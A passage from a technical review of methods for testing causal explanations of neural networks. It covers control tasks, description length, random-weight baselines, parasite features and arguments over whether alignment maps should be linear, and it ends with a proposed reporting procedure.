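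L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that both people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL is the number of bits needed to move from one to the other. E is an average over weights drawn from β. The two codes gave similar results.

For ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. In the layer below, which holds word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173.

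Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the variational result depends on α, so a researcher can choose α to make a favoured probe look simple. They recommend reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A probe lies on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. The area under this frontier, over a fixed range of complexity, summarises the trade-off in one number, the Pareto hypervolume. They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors). They also measure complexity by a probe's accuracy after training on shuffled labels, which works for any kind of probe.

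They found that looking at only one end of the frontier is misleading. With the simplest probes, vectors that merely identify each word seemed to hold more linguistic structure than BERT's hidden states. A probe's accuracy alone reveals little about the hidden states, because under a weak assumption they contain as much information about the task as the sentence itself. The injectivity assumption in the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps has much the same effect.

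Sutter and colleagues, in their paper on the non-linear representation dilemma, present all of these as answers to the probing problem and conclude that the debate was never settled. They note that control tasks have already been adapted to causal abstraction. Description length would be easy to adapt too, because the DAS loss, −ln p, is already a code length, measured in nats rather than bits. A researcher could train φ on a growing set of swaps and add up the code lengths of each new block.

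As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 swaps with two possible outputs, in blocks that end at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The first block takes 1,000 bits for any map. If a rotation then takes 0.1 bits per swap in the second block and 0.05 in the third, its total is 6,400 bits. If a RevNet takes 1 bit per swap and then 0.5, its total is 55,000 bits. Both might end with the same IIA, but the rotation learned the pattern from far fewer swaps.

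A frontier requires a measure of complexity that suits alignment maps. The rank and nuclear norm of a rotation matrix R don't help because they are the same for every rotation of a given layer. The matrix P, which gives the change made by each swap, is more informative because its rank is the number of swapped coordinates. But neither the rank nor the nuclear norm of P would rule out parasite features. In the example with gender and verbs, swapping gender alone gives P a nuclear norm of 1. Adding half of the gender difference to the number coordinate raises the norm only to 1.12, and a rotation that swaps along the diagonal between the gender and number coordinates also gives P a norm of 1.

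### Control tasks for alignment maps

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, applied control tasks to DAS. They collected 29 tasks on English grammar, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each layer and part of the sentence, they fitted a single direction to 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 100 others. Instead of IIA, they measured

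log [p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p′(y_s)/p′(y_b)],

where y_b and y_s are the correct next words for the base and the source, and p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the base before and after the swap. Suppose a swap is meant to change "he" to "she". If "he" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and "she" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the ratio is 8 × 3 = 24, and its natural logarithm is 3.2. A swap with no effect scores 0.

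The control used the same two groups of sentences but different outputs. In the pronoun task, the swap now had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. Each score in the table is an average over tasks and layers, using the best position in each layer.

| Model | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity |
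|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.86 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

(Selectivity can be higher than the effect because a swap can push the control outputs the wrong way.)

In the largest model, DAS had nearly three times the effect of a linear probe's direction but was less selective. At the positions where DAS worked best on the real tasks, its effect on the control must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48, or about 7.5. The probe learns only to separate the two groups of sentences, so its direction stays the same when the output words change, while DAS can search for a new direction that leads to "dog" and "give".

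The control shows that DAS could have produced much of the effect by linking the difference between the sentences to an arbitrary output. It doesn't show that the DAS directions for the real tasks were spurious, because Arora and colleagues fitted separate directions for the control. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues in effect ran the same kind of control when they trained maps to make the carry change a sum by amounts other than 10. Those maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, so selectivity on the carry could be at most 3.4 percentage points.

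The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a control affects a comparison between two alignment maps. Both tasks have two equally common outputs, so chance is 0.50.

| | IIA on the hypothesised algorithm | IIA on the control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Map B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Map A is better evidence that the network has the hypothesised variable, even though map B has the higher IIA. A map like B scores 0.97 even on a variable we made up, so we would expect a score close to its 1.00 whether or not the network has the hypothesised variable. A map like A barely beats chance on the made-up variable, so its 0.95 would be surprising if the network did not have the hypothesised one.

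This reasoning depends on the control being about as hard to fit as a plausible variable that the network lacks. It also doesn't show that B's variable is spurious. B may have found the same variable as A, but with a control score of 0.97 its selectivity can't exceed 0.03. Selectivity therefore can't support a claim based on a map as flexible as B, even if the claim is true. Researchers should report both scores as well as the difference. A score of 0.70 with a control score of 0.30 would also give a selectivity of 0.40, but a control score that far below chance would suggest a problem with the control.

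### Random weights as a baseline

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

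Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a test to guard against similar mistakes in interpretability. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each copy, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or 0.19. p would be 1 for the RevNets that reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, however well they did on the trained models.

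Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of BERT and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes beat chance by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, they did significantly better than on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

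The conclusion the test supports therefore depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In an experiment on place locations, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better, so training had given them information about location beyond what random layers passed on.

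The test takes more compute for alignment maps than for linear probes, because each random network needs a new round of gradient descent. The researcher also has to repeat the whole search on each random network. If the reported IIA is the best across 32 layers and several token positions, the researcher must compare it with the best result from each random network across the same layers and positions.

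Randomising all the weights would probably not expose a parasite feature. Such a feature needs a direction that reliably steers the output, such as one that makes verbs plural, and a random network is unlikely to have one. A harder test would randomise only the layers before the swap. The later layers would still respond to the steering direction, but the earlier layers would no longer have any learned computation of the variable. If a map still reached a high IIA, its success would not depend on the network computing the variable.

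Méloux and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of reporting IIA without a measure of uncertainty. If a map succeeds on 45 of 50 independent swaps, its IIA is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The true margin may be wider, because the same input often appears in several swaps, so they are not independent. Resampling inputs instead of swaps would account for this. Training several maps from different starting points would show how much IIA depends on the starting point.

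### New inputs, more swaps and different map sizes

Testing a map on new swaps can expose memorisation, especially if the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones. On the 410M Pythia model, for instance, the RevNet failed on unfamiliar names when the model's weights were random but succeeded when the model was trained. But the rule that lets a map generalise may be in the map rather than the network, or it may link two unrelated directions that the network uses consistently. Sutter and colleagues' map from topic to sentiment worked on new words, presumably because Llama represents topics and sentiment in much the same way whatever the words are.

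Testing more kinds of intervention can rule out some explanations that fit the existing data equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies an input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 never changes the output, so the network looks as if it needs only one of them, and we can't tell which. But if the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out an explanation that includes only A in the same way. This approach can also separate two algorithms that agree on every swap tested so far, if they disagree on an untested one.

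Researchers should also report IIA over a range of map sizes, with the scores for controls and rival algorithms at each size. If Sutter and colleagues had reported only the RevNets' scores on the network they trained to follow And-Or-And, readers could not have known that rotations favour the correct algorithm. With only the scores for And-Or, readers might have mistaken the rise from 75% with rotations to almost 100% with RevNets for the discovery of a nonlinear variable.

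The number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility when maps have different forms. On GRUs with 64 neurons, a rotation and the onion intervention had similar parameter counts, but only the onion intervention worked. Pimentel and colleagues' shuffled-label measure would suit such comparisons better. For an alignment map, a researcher could shuffle the target outputs among the swaps and record how many of the shuffled outputs each map can fit.

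### Why one check is not enough

Each of the following cases would mislead a researcher who relied on a single result.

| Case | Misleading result | Result that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry in Llama 3.1 8B, probably a parasite feature | Swaps work on new sums | The same kind of map can also change sums by 3 or 7 |
| List in a 64-neuron GRU, a real nonlinear code | Linear swaps of single tokens never work | The onion intervention works 87% of the time |
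| And-Or in a network trained to follow And-Or-And | A RevNet scores almost 100% | The RevNet does equally well on the rival, and rotations favour it |
| Name order in Pythia-410M with random weights | A RevNet scores 100% on familiar names | No map that the researchers tried works on new names |

The first two cases pull in opposite directions, because a stricter limit on maps would guard against parasite features but miss the GRU's list.

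Selectivity can be low even when a variable is real, because the variable can also help a map succeed on the control task. Pythia-1B, for example, appears to use the number of a sentence's subject when it chooses a verb. The direction that separates singular subjects from plural ones would also help a map produce "dog" after singular subjects and "give" after plural ones, as a control might require.

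### A procedure for reporting results

The procedure below combines Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues' frontiers, Méloux and colleagues' recommendations, and the checks that Sutter and colleagues used on parasite features. The full procedure does not appear in any of these papers.

1. Before fitting a map, state the algorithm, at least one rival that gives the same outputs, the swaps that distinguish them, and the layers, positions and kinds of map to search.
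2. Fit maps over a range of sizes, starting with single neurons and rotations, from several random starting points. Report IIA on new inputs with a margin of error, alongside the network's own accuracy, the score for always giving the most common answer, and the result of swapping the whole hidden state.
3. At each size, fit the same kind of map to the rival algorithm and to a control with arbitrary outputs. Report the scores themselves as well as the differences.
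4. Repeat the search on at least 20 networks with random weights, say which weights are random, and report p. If this costs too much for a large model, use fewer networks and give their scores without claiming significance.
5. Test the map on inputs that differ in kind from its training data, such as new names, number ranges or sentence forms.
6. For the map that supports the main claim, plot the intervention landscape, delete the coordinates, and measure how far the altered hidden states lie from natural ones.
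7. Limit the claim to what the results support. If IIA is high but the controls score nearly as well, report that the map can control the output, not that the network uses the variable. If linear maps fail and a nonlinear map succeeds, treat the variable as a candidate until the nonlinear map clearly does better on it than on the controls and rivals. If every map fails, report which maps and sizes failed instead of concluding that the variable is absent.

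## What could justify one class of maps over another

A researcher who tries maps of different complexity will sometimes get conflicting answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to follow And-Or-And, rotations favoured that algorithm, but RevNets also fitted the competing one. They knew which algorithm was right, but nobody knows this for an ordinary network, so a researcher who trusts the rotations there needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

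### How layers read hidden states

The usual argument for linear maps runs as follows:

1. The next layer starts by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix (in transformers, after a normalisation step).
2. Each neuron in that layer therefore receives a weighted sum of the activations, which measures the hidden state along one direction.
3. So any variable that the network uses must lie along one direction, or within a subspace spanned by a few.

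The conclusion doesn't follow, because the layer then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and later layers combine the results. In the Othello example, a disc is black when the coordinates m ("mine" or "theirs") and t (whose turn it is) are both +1 or both −1. Suppose one neuron computes m + t, another computes −m − t, and both set negative results to zero. Their total is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The two neurons together recover the colour, even though each depends on a single direction and no single direction encodes it.

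A defender of linear maps can reply that the network doesn't compute the colour until the next layer, where a linear map would find it. This makes linearity the test of when a variable has been computed, which seems reasonable for Othello. It is less convincing for the onion code in small GRUs. No linear map can swap the second token alone there, but the hidden state is the network's only record of the list, so it would be odd to conclude that the network has not yet stored that token.

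The argument also supports general linear maps better than rotations. A matrix row gives the direction a neuron measures, but not the direction a swap should change. Of the two classes, only general linear maps allow these directions to differ.

### A map as powerful as the next component

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the hidden state. The probe should be linear if that component is a final layer that multiplies the state by a matrix and converts the resulting scores to probabilities, and it should be an attention head if the component is one.

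They measure the information that such a component could extract as

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R),

where R is the hidden states, A is the property of interest, and V is the set of functions that the component can compute. H_V(A) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains under the best function in V without access to R. H_V(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains with access to R.

Pimentel and colleagues used a probe with the same form as an attention head to extract the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT. An attention head compares two words by multiplying their hidden states by two different matrices and taking the dot product of the results. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of the estimated 31.2 bits of grammatical information in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the two matrices to be equal, a restriction modelled on earlier probes, the best result fell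 to 23 bits. An overly simple probe can therefore underestimate how much information a network could use.

However, BERT's trained attention heads did not produce attention weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. The probe showed what an attention head could extract with suitable parameters, but the researchers leave open whether BERT's heads do extract it.

The principle could extend to alignment maps if we allowed φ to compute only coordinates that the next component could compute. This would exclude the map for the circuit with units D1 and D2, because the circuit's output can only copy D2, not compare it with D1. But in a transformer, the next component may be an MLP with thousands of neurons, which could easily compare two units, so the principle would permit the map even if the trained weights did not use D1. A stricter version could use the trained weights, but the researcher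 would then need to already know much of what the map was supposed to reveal.

Parasite features are another problem. A linear map satisfies the principle wherever a matrix reads the hidden state, but it can still combine two unrelated directions.

### What training favours

Linear maps would also be a sensible default if training tended to produce linear representations. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied this mathematically in a small network built only from matrices, with two binary concepts, shape and colour. They took the average difference between the hidden states of squares and circles, once for red objects and once for blue ones. The cosine similarity α between these two differences is 1 if shape has the same direction whatever the colour. At the end of training,

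α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs divided by the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the target outputs. If the network has to report shape and colour as separate labels, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If both ratios are 0.5, α is 0.33.

Greater depth improved the alignment, but nonlinear activation functions weakened it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of the same weakening in two large models, DINOv3 and Gemma 4. In an image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α levelled off well below 1.

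The theory gives some support to linear maps for concepts that a network has to report separately, but intermediate variables may behave differently. In hierarchical equality, the output depends only on whether the two equalities agree, so the target is pure interaction. If we treat the equalities as the two concepts and the inputs also contain some interaction, the formula moves α towards −1. The direction that means "the left pair matches" when the right pair matches would then mean the opposite when the right pair doesn't, and no linear map could swap the left equality alone. This is consistent with the low scores of rotations in the later layers of the equality networks, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to those networks because they are nonlinear.

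### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they match brain recordings to the features of a computational model. They usually fit a linear regression, reasoning that if a linear decoder can recover some information, another part of the brain probably could too. Geiger and colleagues cite Thobani and colleagues (2025), who suggested that arbitrary linear maps may be too permissive, and Ivanova and colleagues (2022), who suggested that linear maps may be needlessly restrictive.

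In artificial networks, linear maps are flexible enough to find parasite features but too restrictive to find the tokens in an onion code. Making the class of allowed maps slightly larger or smaller would reduce one problem and worsen the other, so a better restriction may have to depend on something besides linearity.

### Does every object implement every computation?

Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem when they argued that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, practically any physical object implements any computation. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A, while a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂", the rock has run the program.

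Chalmers replied that to implement a program, an object must have a separate part for each of the several parts of the program's state, and these parts must affect each other as they do in the program. Both conditions must hold for states that could have occurred as well as those that did. The rock fails because our definitions don't specify what it would have done with a different input.

The maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues meet these stricter conditions. Each variable has its own coordinates, and changing them has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. They consider allowing only "natural" ways of dividing up a system, or requiring independent evidence of what its internal states represent. But they point out that neither restriction follows from the usual aim of causal explanation. That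 aim is to predict and control the effects of interventions, and an unrestricted map already gives perfect control.

They answer by separating implementation from explanation. Any map can establish that a network implements an algorithm, but an algorithm that explains the network well should also help us predict what the network will do on inputs we haven't tried or after further training.

They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that this can work. In that study, variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on new versions of a task, for example when a question about prices used a different currency.

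### Would a generalisation test exclude the theorem's maps?

Testing the finished map φ on new inputs would not be enough to rule it out, because the proof builds φ for every possible input. If the inputs are all finite strings, φ already covers names and objects that no researcher has tried.

Such a map still can't help with prediction. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network's responses, and the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so we can't use the map to predict whether the network will succeed on an unfamiliar input. If we build the map from a sample, swaps on new inputs will generally fail, because the proof leaves the map arbitrary outside that sample. Further training could also break the map, because hidden states chosen for their effects under the old weights may have different effects under the new ones.

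Geiger and colleagues' condition therefore excludes these maps as good explanations, though not as implementations. It still allows some spurious learned maps. The RevNet that matched And-Or to a network trained on And-Or-And worked on new inputs, and so did the linear map that made a sentence's topic control its sentiment.

They also expect an algorithm to generalise only if its variables are "native to how the system works". This is plausible, but the researcher hoped to learn from the map whether a variable is native. They expect the right restriction on the map to vary with the task and the kind of system, and they don't conclude that the map should always be linear.

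They adopt the condition that part of a network can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, which suggests another test. If a network wrongly treats two objects as equal, for example, its equality variable should be wrong, and this should help explain the wrong answer. With the RevNets fitted to untrained Pythia models, a swap that should have changed nothing corrected the model's mistakes, so these maps can't explain those mistakes.

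### Choosing case by case

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the class of maps separately for each analysis. If there is reason to think a variable is linear, a linear map may be appropriate. Otherwise, researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma.

The result therefore depends on an assumption. The researcher can conclude only that if the network stores this variable linearly, it uses the left equality. That is still informative if there is independent evidence for linearity. If the only evidence is earlier successes with linear maps, the argument is circular, because those searches could never have found a nonlinear variable. Csordás and colleagues had some independent evidence about their GRUs, because the way the gates closed helped explain why small networks would use an onion code.

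Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, two characters disagree about what counts as an intervention. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she expects A to stay the same when B is set to 5. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia says that Omar must have also intervened on A. Because she accepts the experiment only when A stays the same, no result could prove her wrong.

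Jørgensen and colleagues show that this circularity follows from four reasonable requirements:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we consider.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

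For any action that changes the data, these requirements together amount to Sofia's rule, under which every causal model that fits the original data also passes every experiment. To avoid this, we have to give up at least one requirement. For example, we can decide in advance to count only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Any other action then doesn't count, even if its effects match what the model predicts for some intervention.

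DAS has a similar risk. To find the change to a hidden state that counts as setting the left equality to false, it searches for changes that produce the expected output. If φ can be any bijection and the theorem's assumptions hold, a suitable φ always exists. The experiment can fail if a researcher limits φ before the search, then freezes it and tests it on new swaps.

This is a good reason to restrict φ in advance, but not a reason to restrict it to linear maps specifically. A small RevNet of fixed size can also fail, as it did on the algorithm that copies the first object.

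### When several algorithms fit one network

Even a strict limit on maps may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms, mapping each algorithm's variables only to groups of whole neurons, without even a rotation. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to assign their variables to neurons.

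They then trained more networks on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of matches, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

These networks have only a handful of distinct inputs, so only a few swaps could distinguish the algorithms. A richer task would probably rule out more algorithms, but language models are also far larger, and fewer could be ruled out in larger networks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

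Méloux and colleagues question whether we need a unique explanation. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may be equally good.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also stresses practical results, recommending a search for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Potts concedes that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, but rejects the view that neural networks are beyond understanding. Potts argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are deterministic. But complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, as the XOR network shows.

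Usefulness alone can't settle the choice of maps either, because a map that works for one purpose may fail for another. For example, someone can use the probable parasite feature for the carry to change Llama's answer to a sum, but deleting that feature won't stop Llama from adding.

### Changes of coordinates that preserve an abstraction

Some maps that look different are the same explanation in different coordinates. A researcher might assign a block of coordinates to each variable and then change the coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that each variable is guaranteed to keep its own block if the researcher makes an invertible change within each block, then reorders the coordinates and keeps track of where each block has moved. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction that someone could have built on those blocks.

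For example, suppose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 and belong to different variables. A map could replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are the same. Setting the original x₁ to 0 would then require copying x₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The map for D1 and D2 made the same kind of change when it replaced D2 with the comparison D1==D2.

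A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose a variable records only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and x₃ belongs to another variable. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether x₁ and x₂ differ, so the first variable keeps its value.

This result separates maps by whether they mix variables, regardless of whether they are linear. We can bend the circle of weekdays into another shape within its own plane and keep the same abstraction, so two RevNets that differ only within blocks count as one explanation. A rotation that mixes the coordinates of two variables is not guaranteed to keep the abstraction, even though it is linear. But the theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the blocks, and it preserves spurious variables as well as genuine ones.

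In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks follow the same algorithm, without specifying what it is. They take variants of the first network that should share its algorithm, and check whether the second network's hidden states are as similar to the variants' hidden states as the first network's are.

To test this, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two use counting. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the method is less able to tell the networks apart. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect broad differences between algorithms, but it measures similarity by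 how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into the other's. If one network stored a list in separate subspaces and another stored it in an onion code, the method might classify them as running different algorithms when only the storage differed.
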